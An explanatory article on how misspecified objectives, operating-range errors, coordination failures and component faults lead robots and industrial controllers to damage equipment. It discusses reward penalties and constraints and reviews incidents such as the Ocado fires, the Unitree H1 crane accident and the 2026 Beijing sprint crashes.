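# How equipment damage from misspecified robot and industrial AI objectives is prevented and handled

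## What counts as equipment damage from a misspecified objective?

Robots and industrial controllers sometimes break gears, tools, products or plant while doing what their designers told or trained them to do. This happens when the objective, meaning what the machine is supposed to achieve, doesn't account for the damage. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues used a reward that included forward speed to train small humanoid robots to play football. The robots' fast gaits and hard kicks broke their knee gears.

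An objective is *misspecified* if the machine can meet it in a way its designers would reject. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a magic lamp that grants a wish exactly as spoken, which may not be what the person wanted. *Equipment damage* means that the robot, its tools, its surroundings or the plant it controls breaks, or wears more than it would in normal use. A gearbox that fails within minutes counts, but one that reaches the end of its expected life does not, because gears wear in normal use.

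### Objectives, rewards and constraints

Objectives come in several forms. A machining program is a list of instructions. A heating controller has a *setpoint*, a target value, such as a water temperature, that it is designed to maintain. A learning robot has a *reward function*, a formula that scores its behaviour during training. The footballers' reward function was a weighted sum of components, including forward speed. The training algorithm runs a simulated robot, adds up its scores (later ones count slightly less) and adjusts the robot's *policy* to raise the expected total. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into commands, and in the footballers it is a neural network.

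Designers can bring damage into this scheme by subtracting it from the reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier reward for learning to walk, speed minus effort minus pain, where "pain" stands for joints pushing against their limits and the force of the ground on the feet. With this kind of reward, extra speed can outweigh extra pain. Suppose a gentle gait earns 10 for speed and loses 2 for pain, while a violent one earns 14 and loses 5. Leaving effort aside, the violent gait gets the higher reward, 9 compared with 8.

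The alternative is a *constraint*, a limit the system must respect no matter how much reward it would gain by breaking it. Capping pain at 3 rules out the violent gait, however fast it is. The paper then reformulates the walking problem using constraints.

A "limit" in a list of rewards may be a penalty rather than a constraint. *PROOF* (2026), which concerns four-legged robots that meet conditions unlike those they were trained in, lists all its reward weights. Under those weights, a single joint working at its maximum of 30 newton-metres lowers the robot's reward by 0.09 points, and a joint that exceeds a "power limit" of 300 watts lowers it by 10. The second penalty is over a hundred times the first, but a policy can still exceed the power limit and come out ahead if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

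The *operating range* is the set of conditions for which developers trained a policy or wrote a program. Haarnoja and colleagues varied the friction of the simulated floor between 0.5 and 1.0, attached up to half a kilogram to the torso of a 3.5-kilogram robot, and delayed its sensor readings by 10 to 50 milliseconds. These conditions are part of the operating range. Policies trained without this variation and without random pushes had such a narrow range that the real robots fell over every step or two.

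### From the task goal to the gear

A command passes through several layers of software and hardware before anything moves, and each layer has different information about damage. The footballers' control system is a convenient example because its designers described it in detail.

The top-level goal is to score and stop the opponent from scoring. Designers can include a penalty for damage at this level, but only during training. The finished robot runs the policy without using the reward, so a penalty they forgot will still be missing.

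The policy receives joint positions, acceleration, rotation and the positions of the ball, the goals and the opponent forty times a second, and outputs a target angle for each of the robot's twenty joints. Its inputs don't include motor temperature, motor current or the state of the gears, so it can't ease the load on a cracking knee unless the crack already makes the robot move abnormally.

The motion controller then turns the target angles into targets the motors can follow. It first clips each angle to a hand-chosen range that gives the limbs room to move but makes them unlikely to hit one another. It then smooths the result by setting each new target to 0.8 times the previous target plus 0.2 times the policy's output. If that output jumps by 10 degrees and stays there, the target moves 2 degrees in the first step and a total of about 6.7 degrees within five steps, or an eighth of a second.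 *WARL* (2026) describes much the same arrangement, in which a lower-level controller converts clipped joint angles to torques, as conventional for legged robots.

Makers of robot arms often add firmer limits at this level. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* sets maximum values for each joint's position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the arm aborts its motion if a command exceeds one of them. These limits describe only the arm's own movement, so a slow, smooth push can crush an egg against a table without exceeding any of them.

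The motor drive sits inside the servo, a unit that combines motor, gears and electronics. It compares the target angle with the measured one and sets the voltage accordingly. Of all the layers, it measures the hardware most directly. According to ROBOTIS's *XM430-W350*, the manual for the type of servo the footballers use, the drive reads current, temperature and supply voltage. By default it cuts the torque after a persistent overload, an electrical fault or a temperature above 80 °C. Its checks do not cover gear wear or short blows, such as the shock of a landing foot, which is over too quickly to trigger the overload check.

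The bottom layer is mechanical, here a train of metal gears that turns the joint once for every 353.5 revolutions of the motor. The gears have no wear sensor, and a shock at the foot reaches them through the joint without passing through any of the software above. Haarnoja and colleagues noticed wear indirectly, when the robots' performance declined quickly. They attributed the decline mainly to loose hip joints and miscalibrated position sensors, and had to service the robots regularly.

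### Physical routes to damage

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026), a simulation framework for household robots, sorts damage into mechanical, thermal and fluid. It divides mechanical damage by cause into *impact*, such as a collision or a drop, and *sustained* load, such as squeezing an object or pushing it against a fixed surface. Materials respond differently to the two; a paper cup, for example, usually survives a fall better than a squeeze.

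Sustained overload can also arise inside the robot. *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) reports that the policy of a simulated two-legged robot occasionally settled into unrealistic postures that kept excessive torque on particular joints. A soft constraint based on each motor's safety margin suppressed these postures. The training ran in simulation, so no hardware broke, but a real motor would have carried the load for as long as the robot held the posture.

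*Fatigue* is cracking caused by many repeated loads, each of which the part can bear on its own. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, studied it in Leo, a two-legged robot whose reward favoured fast, energy-efficient walking. Gears have a little play between their teeth, known as backlash, and when the torque reverses, the teeth cross the gap and engage on the other side. Leo's learning involved large and rapidly changing torques. When Leo did not first learn from a preprogrammed controller, its gearboxes could withstand only five minutes of learning.

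Falls were Leo's other source of damage, and in simulation a method that drastically reduced gear fatigue still produced many falls. Preventing one kind of damage may therefore do little to prevent another. Similarly, a measure that captures one kind of damage can miss another. The mechanical model in *OopsieVerse* counts only load above a threshold, so it misses fatigue from many smaller loads.

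Heat can damage equipment, whether it comes from a flame, a hot surface or the machine's own motors. ROBOTIS warns that a high current over a long period might damage the motor. Extreme cold can ruin objects too. Liquids can corrode parts, make some materials swell and short-circuit electronics. A robot that spills a glass of water on a laptop can damage it without applying any force to it.

### Four kinds of cause

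Quite different mistakes can end in the same broken gear, and the remedy depends on which one it was.

| Cause | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omitted a cost | Under the planned conditions, does the machine meet its objective as well or better by causing the damage? | A walking robot earns more for a gait that cracks its knees |
| A sound policy ran outside its operating range | Does the damage stop when the planned conditions return? | An arm that trained on light boxes lifts a heavy one |
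| Poor coordination between machines | Does each machine work without damage when it runs alone? | Two arms, each on a correct path, reach into the same bin |
| A component failed | Did a part depart from its own specification before the damage began? | A faulty position sensor leads a joint to hit its end stop |

Only the first case is misspecification in the strict sense. The objective ranks the damaging behaviour as high as a harmless one, or higher, and more training doesn't fix this because a better policy collects the reward more reliably. In the other three cases, the objective may be sound. CSET similarly groups AI safety problems into robustness, assurance and specification. A policy that fails in unfamiliar conditions is a robustness problem.

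Still, whoever deploys a policy is claiming, explicitly or by default, that the floor, load and speed are within the range it was trained for. If someone straps two kilograms of camera equipment to one of the robot footballers, which trained with at most half a kilogram of extra weight, that claim is false. The flaw is in the deployment rather than the reward function, and it is fair to call it a specification error by the deployer.

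Safety engineers often draw the boundary more widely. Thomas, in an MIT thesis on hazard analysis, describes "component interaction accidents", which can happen even when systems operate as designed and no component fails. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a slide deck, distinguishes these from accidents caused by component failure, and traces most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, such as wrong assumptions about how the controlled system operates. On that view, the first three causes in the table can all be specification errors. The narrower usage is practical because it separates cases where the reward needs rewriting from cases where the deployment needs restricting. Even under the narrower usage, the coordination problem counts as a misspecified objective if a single program controls both arms at the bin and its objective has no penalty for collisions.

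One cause can also lead to another. A robot whose reward ignores wear can loosen its own joints, and the loose joints can then put its policy outside the operating range. An investigator who looks only at the last step will record a component failure. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) measured how degraded joints affect a policy's performance. With many degraded joints on Cassie, a two-legged robot, an ordinary policy earned a total reward of 3.94, compared with 40.50 for the paper's own method.

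### Machines that follow written instructions

The test for an omitted cost also applies to machines that do not learn. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes the traditional way to build a robot controller, in which engineers devise a detailed strategy and write it out in source code. Those instructions are then the objective. If a program sends a computer-controlled milling machine along a path that crosses a clamp, the machine follows the program correctly until it drives its spindle, the rotating shaft that holds the cutting tool, into the clamp.

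MoldMaking Technology's *The Danger Zone* names programming errors and setup mistakes as the two main causes of spindle crashes, and estimates that one crash can cost a workshop more than $50,000 in repairs and lost production. A programmed path that runs through a clamp is a flaw in the objective, whereas a misplaced clamp is a setup mistake that puts a sound program outside the conditions it was written for.

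Omissions in instructions and rewards are discovered in different ways. A milling program does damage only where its author sent the tool, and a workshop can find many of these collisions by simulating the program before running the machine. A training algorithm tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, so it can find a gap in the reward that no engineer had considered.

An alarm can have the wrong specification. *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply that normally had enough pressure for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm signaled when to bring in another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the alarm did not sound because the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect a loss of supply.

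*Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, collects control-system incidents, and its analysis is unchanged since the first edition of 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 incidents, and changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20%. The rest were attributed to design, installation, operation and maintenance. HSE wanted to illustrate preventable defects, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs across industry. The "specification" category also includes requirements for a whole control system, which is broader than a machine's objective.

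## Which incidents have damaged equipment, and what caused them?

There are few public accounts of robots damaging equipment, and most give little detail about the cause. Of the cases below, investigators published a cause only for the 2019 fire at an Ocado warehouse in Andover, England, which an ordinary electrical fault started. A series of crashes at a robot sports event in Beijing in August 2026 is the best candidate for damage from a misspecified objective, but the evidence consists of news reports, videos and brief remarks by engineers.

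| Case | Damage | Evidence about the cause | Most likely kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Hamtramck, from 1985 | Robots covered in paint, a smashed car body, stopped production | Two books, neither with a technical explanation | Poor coordination for the paint robots; unknown for the welding machine |
| Ocado, Andover, February 2019 | The whole warehouse, at a cost of £100 million | Fire authority's report, based partly on camera footage | Component failure |
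| Ocado, Erith, July 2021 | Less than 1% of the robots' grid; no published cost | Company statement | Poor coordination, unconfirmed |
| Unitree H1 on a crane, July 2025 | The robot, and a crane that fell over; no published cost | The handler's own explanation and an unverified video | Policy outside its operating range |
| Figure AI, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit | A gash in a refrigerator door; no published cost | A former employee's allegation; the company disputes the lawsuit | Unknown |
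| Sprinting robots, Beijing, August 2026 | Several robots crashed, some with sparks or fire; no published cost | News reports and engineers' remarks | Objective omitted a cost, perhaps deliberately |

### Two fires at Ocado

Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology, stores groceries in blocks called grids. Robots drive across the top of the grids to collect the groceries. Ocado's Andover warehouse had more than 500 robots and two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high.

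At 1:41 one morning in February 2019, an electrical arc started a fire while an Ocado robot was charging. The timeline in Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) draws on Ocado's camera footage. The air-sampling detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 2:15. The sprinklers came on at 2:26. Staff trying to put out the fire themselves turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after ignition. Crews from seven fire services then fought the fire for four days but could not save the building.

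Ocado put the cost of the Andover warehouse fire at £100 million, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. The site had provided about 10% of the company's delivery capacity. Sharecast News reported that rebuilding it would take at least two years and that roughly 400 jobs were at risk.

The fire service and Ocado's insurers concluded that a fault in a battery charging unit had set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The charger was a first-generation model that Ocado used only at Andover. Ocado later removed the lids from its robots, saying they had served "no practical purpose", as Logistics Manager reported in *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*.

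The Andover fire began when a component, the charger, failed. A better objective for the robots would not have prevented the arc. The failed detection system, the late call and the five minutes without sprinklers explain much of the loss, but they were also unrelated to the robots' objective. News coverage can blur the distinction between a component failure and a misspecified objective. Bateman, in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, recalled Andover as an earlier fire in which Ocado's robots had been "implicated".

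The later fire that Bateman reported is harder to classify. It started on 16 July 2021, when three robots collided on the grid of Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London. Fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended, and they had the fire under control about thirteen and a half hours after the first call (London Fire Brigade, 2021). Around 800 staff left the building, and nobody was hurt. The site handled about 150,000 orders a week, and The Grocer reported that Ocado cancelled thousands or moved them to other warehouses.

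According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later. The company credited its fire containment measures, many of which it had introduced after a safety review in 2019.

The statement gives the collision as the cause of the fire but doesn't explain the collision. The fire brigade was still investigating when it published its notice. The traffic software may have sent several robots to the same place. That would be poor coordination, or a misspecified objective if a single program planned all the routes without a penalty for collisions. But a robot that stopped because of a broken wheel or a lost radio link could cause the same pile-up, and that would be a component failure. Poor coordination is the most natural guess for a collision between three machines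 that share a grid.

### General Motors' Hamtramck plant

General Motors opened its Hamtramck plant in Michigan in 1985 with some of the most advanced automation of the time. According to Paul Ingrassia and Joseph White's 1994 book *Comeback*, when GM tried to speed up the assembly line, the painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars, and GM had to truck the cars across town to a 57-year-old Cadillac plant for repainting. When a large computer-controlled welding machine smashed a car body, the whole line stopped, and workers waited while managers called in the contractor's technicians. Ars Technica's *Experts say Tesla has repeated car industry mistakes from the 1980s* reproduces the book's account.

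Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst, gave a similar account in the book *Rude Awakening*. According to a summary in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005), robots painted each other, lines stood still for hours while technicians debugged software, and computers sent wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars.

Two books support the story of the paint robots, but the evidence for the smashed car bodies is thinner. It includes *Comeback* and a student page at the University of Texas that summarises a 1991 article. According to that page, robots also "dismembered each other", and the plant was still running at half its capacity a year after it opened. Neither book mentions dismemberment in the passages that the press has reproduced or summarised, so that detail is less reliable.

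The paint robots' failure looks like a coordination problem, since each robot could presumably have painted a car correctly on its own. A missing car could also explain it, because Ingrassia and White mention a computer-guided dolly that went off course. If a car was missing from its place, a correct painting program would have been running outside its operating range and would have sprayed whatever stood behind that spot. The programs themselves may also have contained errors, as Keller's mention of wrong instructions suggests. The record doesn't provide enough information to tell which of these explanations applies to the welding machine.

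Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager, recalled that simply removing the "unproved and misapplied technology" improved production and efficiency. Removing it would have helped whatever the cause, so the improvement doesn't help identify it. There is no published figure for the damage. The billions of dollars often quoted in connection with Hamtramck are what GM spent on robotics during the 1980s, not the cost of repairs.

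### The Unitree H1 on a crane

In July 2025, a video spread online of a humanoid robot thrashing while it hung from a crane, until the whole apparatus crashed to the ground near people. The robot was a 47-kilogram H1 from the Chinese company Unitree. It belonged to REK, which develops fighting robots that people control through virtual-reality headsets. Cix Liv of REK posted the video and asked viewers to make it go viral "so I can pay for repairs".

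Liv later blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). A full-body policy controls the arms, legs and torso together, and one of its main jobs on a two-legged robot is to keep the robot upright.

When a robot standing on the floor leans forward, its policy presses the toes down, and the floor pushes back, turning the body upright. Suppose each correction removes a fifth of the lean. A lean of 10 degrees shrinks to 8, then to 6.4, and after ten corrections to about 1 degree. The robot footballers' policy issued forty commands a second, so at that rate ten corrections would take a quarter of a second.

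For a robot hanging in the air, the likely sequence is different:

1. The rope holds the torso at an angle that the policy treats as a lean, say 10 degrees.
2. The policy commands the leg movements that would correct this lean on the floor. The feet have nothing to push against, so the legs swing freely.
3. A swinging leg turns the torso a little in the opposite direction, because the motors can only turn one part of the robot against another. When the leg stops, this turning stops too, and the robot's weight pulls the torso back towards its hanging angle.
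4. The lean is still about 10 degrees after ten corrections, so the policy keeps issuing new ones. If it learned to answer a persistent lean with bigger and faster steps, as a robot needs to do when it stumbles, the swings grow.
5. The swings also rock the robot on its rope. The sensors measure this as further leaning and rotation, and the policy responds to movements that its own commands produced.

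A steady lean alone might only make the robot hold its legs in an odd position. The rocking in the last step could turn a useless correction into thrashing, and it also pulls the crane sideways.

This mechanism is likely, but nobody has confirmed it. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* described a similar explanation for an earlier clip of what was believed to be an H1. That robot's head was tied to a stand, so it may have registered a fall and made violent corrections. The explanation came from a YouTube channel, and Unitree had not confirmed it. New Atlas also considered that the handlers might have run a program that didn't execute as expected. A log of the REK robot's tilt readings and motor commands could help test the mechanism. If it is right, the readings should match the robot's movements in the video, and the lean should persist despite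 the corrections. Readings that didn't match the video would suggest a faulty sensor.

Liv's explanation puts the case in the second category, a policy used outside its operating range. The policy may have worked well for a robot standing on its feet, and the mistake was to switch it on while the robot hung from a frame meant to protect it. The evidence comes almost entirely from Liv, who wanted the video to spread, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Nobody had independently verified the clip when Ngo reported on it. But Liv had little to gain from blaming REK's own mistake rather than Unitree's hardware. Liv's posts, as Ngo reports them, don't give a repair cost, but New Atlas lists the price of an H1 as $90,000.

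### The refrigerator door at Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California. He claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gruendel's complaint against Figure AI alleges that a robot "malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator", narrowly missing an employee standing next to the robot. The punch allegedly left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the passage and a company spokesperson, who said that Figure AI had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the claims "falsehoods" that the company would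 "thoroughly discredit in court".

The denial covers the lawsuit as a whole, and the press accounts don't include a separate response about the refrigerator, a date for the punch or a technical cause. Gruendel alleges that impact tests in July 2025 showed forces more than twice those needed to fracture an adult's skull. If that is correct, a robot could plausibly have damaged a steel door. But the test results come from the same complaint, so they don't independently confirm the story.

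"Malfunction" could describe any of the four kinds of cause, so the incident is best left unclassified. For example, a sensor might have failed, the policy might have met a situation outside its training, or the robot might have executed a bad command exactly as it received it. Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired after warning* that Gruendel asked for a jury trial. That November 2025 coverage predates any ruling, and the current state of the lawsuit is unclear.

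### The sprinters in Beijing

Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, won the 100 metres final in 8.64 seconds at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. It then ran into a padded barrier beyond the finish line, as did several other robots. Sparks flew from some of them, and staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers. According to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), almost all the runners eventually left on stretchers.

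The speed explains why even a padded wall can break a robot. The winner averaged 11.6 metres per second, or about 42 kilometres per hour. A robot that hits a wall at that speed has as much kinetic energy as one that has fallen 6.8 metres.

*This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video of a robot that ran past the finish line at full speed, hit a cushioned wall, stumbled backwards and fell, with sparks shooting from its hip. Landymore could not confirm the video but noted that footage from several angles suggested it was real. In another video, Unitree's new "Superman" robot failed to slow down after a training run and hit an electrical box.

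Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, also reports that a robot broke at the waist during practice, and identifies it as a Unitree H1. Mullick writes that the robot veered off the track near the finish and hit equipment at the side, while Landymore doesn't name the model and says it failed to stop. If both articles describe the same crash, their accounts of what went wrong differ. An objective that ignored stopping could explain a failure to stop, but veering off the track suggests that the robot had lost control of its direction.

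The crashes in the final are the closest match to an objective with no penalty for damage. Officials measure a sprint at the finish line, so a robot that then hits the wall gets the same result as one that stops gently, even under the conditions its team had planned for. A team that spends its time on braking rather than speed may even do worse.

It is less clear that anyone made a mistake. The track had a padded barrier at the end, so the organisers evidently expected some robots to reach it. On the evening of the final, Gao Dawei, an engineer on one of the Tiangong Ultra teams, told Xinhua that the team had compromised to get the most performance out of the robot (*工程师解密人形机器人百米跑，为啥最后都要“撞墙”*, 2026). The published remark doesn't specify the compromise, but the article's headline asks why the sprinters all end up hitting the wall, so it probably concerned stopping. If the team knowingly accepted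 a damaged robot in exchange for a record, it made a trade-off, and the objective was not misspecified.

Another, simpler explanation is that the teams wanted their robots to stop but couldn't make them. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) describes robots that were "unable to brake after the race". Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that developed Tiangong Ultra, told the outlet that motion control becomes extremely difficult at very high speeds. To stop, a running robot has to shed a lot of energy, rebalance and change from one kind of movement to another. TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* (2026) reports that researchers have managed this in simulation but not with real sprinting robots, though it names no engineer as its source.

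These explanations are compatible, since a team may give little weight to stopping both because it is difficult and because it wins no medals. The reward functions would show whether the teams penalised hard impacts or rewarded a controlled stop. "Omitted cost" is a reasonable description of the competition's scoring, but without the reward functions it is only a guess about the robots' training.

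Robots have also broken in other races, with even less explanation of the cause. Smithsonian Magazine's *World's First Robot Olympics Features Soccer, Kickboxing and Lots of Falling Down* (2025) reports that at the first Games, in August 2025, one robot's head came off on a bend during the 1,500 metres, and another robot fell and lost an arm. Fox News' *Chinese marathon robot falls, break dances itself to pieces* (2026) reports that a robot fell and broke apart at a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026. Tang's remarks about the 2026 Games suggest one possible cause of the accident on the bend, since poor control can throw a fast robot off balance there, but a loose neck joint would also explain it.

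### Limits of public incident records

Most of these cases became public for reasons that had little to do with their technical cause. The Ocado fires needed fire engines, the gash at Figure AI came up in an employment dispute, REK published its own accident to raise money, and the sprinters crashed in front of cameras. When a robot cracks a gearbox in private, there is usually no public record. Workplace accident registers rarely include such damage because they mainly record injuries.

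Companies seldom publish breakages, and the Andover report shows a possible reason. Before releasing the cause of the fire, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority weighed the public interest against Ocado's commercial interests. It wanted to use the case to promote sprinklers but acknowledged that publication might affect its relationships with other companies. Researchers, though, sometimes report in their papers what their robots broke during training. Some companies may not even keep internal records. Gruendel alleges that Figure AI had no formal incident-reporting system, and cites the refrigerator as evidence that the company was failing to track near misses.

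Incident databases collect what becomes public, but they can add errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that labels some summaries and classifications "AI generated". The summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) attributes the H1 accident to a malfunction. It leaves out the explanation by Liv, the handler, that a policy was running in the wrong conditions, so a reader would probably assume a hardware or software fault.

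OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) combines several accidents in one entry, so counting entries would understate the number of broken robots. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, files the Ars Technica article with the Hamtramck passage under "Poor Performance of Tesla Factory Robots" and dates it to 2016, although the text covers later events. A search for General Motors accidents in the 1980s could therefore easily miss the article.

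Nobody can calculate a damage rate from these cases because the public record never gives both the number of breakages and the amount of use. The 2026 Games come closest. Xinhua reports totals of 2,056 robots and 1,301 contests, but nobody has published a count of the robots that broke. AP reports that "several" hit the barrier and that almost all the runners in the final left on stretchers, but a robot on a stretcher may only have a flat battery. For Ocado's warehouses, the record includes two fires, but not the total operating hours or the number of collisions that didn't start a fire.

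## Why do robots trained by trial and error break their own parts?

Robots that learn by trial and error break their parts in two main ways. A robot that trains on real hardware has to try many movements before it finds good ones, and this *exploration* wears out its motors, gears and joints. Training in a simulator avoids that wear, but the finished policy may exploit something that the reward or the simulator leaves out, and then cause damage when developers run it on a real machine.

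### Wear from exploration

At the start of training, the algorithm has no information about which commands are useful, so it tries random ones. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot designed to survive these random commands. It has four 3D-printed legs and eight motors, weighs 1.2 kilograms and costs about $2,200 in parts. It learned to walk from scratch on the laboratory floor in about an hour.

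The researchers tested two learning algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic normally begins with 5,000 random commands, which would take ten minutes on this robot. They reduced this to 2,000 commands, or four minutes, partly to spare the hardware, and the robot learned about as well. The other algorithm, SARSA(λ), kept exploring for the whole trial. About a quarter of the time, it picked at random from eight prepared half-second leg movements, making around 2,400 random picks in an 80-minute trial.

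The Open Ant tolerates this treatment mainly because its motors are large for its size. Lupu and colleagues calculated that a knee has to hold about 0.66 newton-metres when the robot stands on two legs, and the motor's nominal torque is 0.82. They also built a cheaper version, whose knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings because their nominal torque is only 0.28 newton-metres for a load of 0.54. When the researchers stalled the robot's joints by putting a heavy weight on it, one motor reached 72 °C and shut down after about half an hour.

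Parts of the sturdier version still failed during development. The feet wore through from repeated impacts, a hip cover fractured, and leg housings cracked under accumulated stress. Vibration seems to have shaken a plug and interrupted the power supply. One leg broke during a learning run, possibly because a screw was missing, and the researchers repaired it within ten minutes.

An older paper, *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), presented a three-fingered robot hand and a four-legged robot designed for long training on real hardware. Over twelve months, two laboratories logged about 14,000 hours of training and broke 29 motors, or about one every 480 hours. The failure rate was similar at both sites, although the totals are approximate and include the period when the robots were still being developed. Routine maintenance was mostly tightening screws that repeated collisions had loosened.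 Broken motors were easy to replace because the robots are built from identical motor modules.

A laboratory can plan for a motor breaking every few weeks, but not for gearboxes like those in the robot Leo, which could withstand only minutes of learning without preparation.

### The footballers' knee gears

Haarnoja and colleagues avoided wear from trial and error by training their robot footballers in a simulator. Learning to score took 580 days of simulated play, which many robots running in parallel completed in 158 hours. The researchers then ran the trained policies on real robots without further training.

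The reward included forward speed because an untrained robot almost never scores, which leaves the algorithm little to learn from if only goals are rewarded. When Haarnoja and colleagues removed the speed term, the robot did not learn to score.

But a fast gait also lands hard, and a hard kick sends a shock back up the leg. On the real robots, these impacts often overloaded the knees and broke their gears. The same impacts had been harmless in training, because simulated gears don't break and the reward didn't account for the load on them.

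The researchers then added a penalty for the load on the knees. The simulator calculates the torque, or twisting force, that each impact puts on the joint. The penalty ignores torque below 5 newton-metres and adds up the peaks above that level over time, so both a higher peak and a longer one cost more. In the simulation, a motor could produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, so it could not reach the threshold by itself. The penalty therefore mainly targets shocks from the ground and the ball, which were what broke the gears. (The list of reward terms describes the penalty simply as the size of the knee torque, without a threshold, so the exact formula is uncertain.)

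The robots also often leaned forward as they walked. This made them faster, but on real hardware they would often fall. The researchers added a reward for staying upright, which is full for a tilt of up to 11.5 degrees and drops to zero at about 23 degrees.

With both terms in place, the new policies "rarely broke knee gears" and still played well. The robots also still walked quickly, at 0.57 metres per second, nearly three times as fast as with the manufacturer's scripted controller.

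The penalty's contribution is less clear, because the paper doesn't report how many gears broke before and after the change. The researchers tested the effect of removing the speed terms from the reward, but not of removing the knee penalty, which they considered necessary for real robots. They also changed the hardware, putting bumpers on the torso, replacing forearms that snagged on cables, and modifying the hips to spread the load. None of these changes strengthened the knees, so the penalty is the most likely explanation. Rubber tiles on the pitch may also have helped by softening each step.

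### How large should a penalty be?

A penalty works only if its weight *w*, the number that multiplies it in the reward, is in the right range. In an invented example, a fast gait earns 10 points for the task and has a torque penalty of 2. A slow gait earns 8 points and has a penalty of 0.5, and standing still earns 0 points with no penalty. The total reward is the points minus *w* times the penalty.

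| Weight *w* | Fast gait (10 − 2*w*) | Slow gait (8 − 0.5*w*) | Standing still | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 0 | The fast gait, which breaks its gears |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | The slow gait |
| 20 | −30 | −2 | 0 | To stand still |

The slow gait scores higher than the fast one when 8 − 0.5*w* > 10 − 2*w*, so *w* must be above about 1.33. It scores higher than standing still when 8 − 0.5*w* > 0, so *w* must also be below 16. If *w* is below this range, the robot uses the fast gait and breaks, and if *w* is above it, the robot stands still.

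A developer could find a range this wide in a few attempts, but sometimes no weight works. Suppose the slow gait earned only 3 points and had a cost of 1. It would beat the fast gait only if *w* were above 7, and standing still only if *w* were below 3, so no weight would make it the best option. A constraint that capped the torque cost at 1 would still select the slow gait, because it would rule out the fast gait, and standing still earns no points.

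Haarnoja and colleagues chose their reward weights through an extensive search, and suggest that constraints might give better results. In their final reward, an extra metre per second of forward speed adds 0.1 points, while an extra newton-metre of penalised knee torque subtracts 0.01. Ignoring any effect on goals scored, a gait that is 0.1 metres per second faster therefore raises the reward if it adds less than 1 newton-metre of penalised torque.

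In one *ROBEL* task, a robot hand had to keep turning an object at a steady speed. The reward included up to 60 points for keeping the object close to its target angle, minus a penalty for fast joint movements. That penalty would be only 6 points if all nine joints moved at 2 radians per second (about 115 degrees per second). Ahn and colleagues counted how often joints came close to the end of their range, moved too fast or drew too much current, and found that policies that succeeded at the task still committed many of these violations. The small penalty is a plausible cause, though the researchers did not test other weights.

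In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk over rough ground. They subtracted points whenever a shank or knee touched the terrain, "to avoid hardware damage". At full weight, the penalty was 0.1 points per time step, while moving at the commanded speed earned up to 0.75, so a policy that could keep up only by scraping a knee would still have gained by doing so. If the robot's body hit the ground or a joint exceeded its torque limit, the attempt ended and the policy lost any reward it could still have earned, which was a stronger deterrent.

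ANYmal's contact penalty started small and grew during training, so the robot could learn to walk before learning to walk gently. This is one way to avoid ending up with a robot that won't move. ANYmal still hesitated in front of steps higher than 32 centimetres, which was useful because they were at or beyond its physical limits. It later completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling, stopping only for fresh batteries and a detached shoe. The hike alone doesn't show how much the contact penalty contributed.

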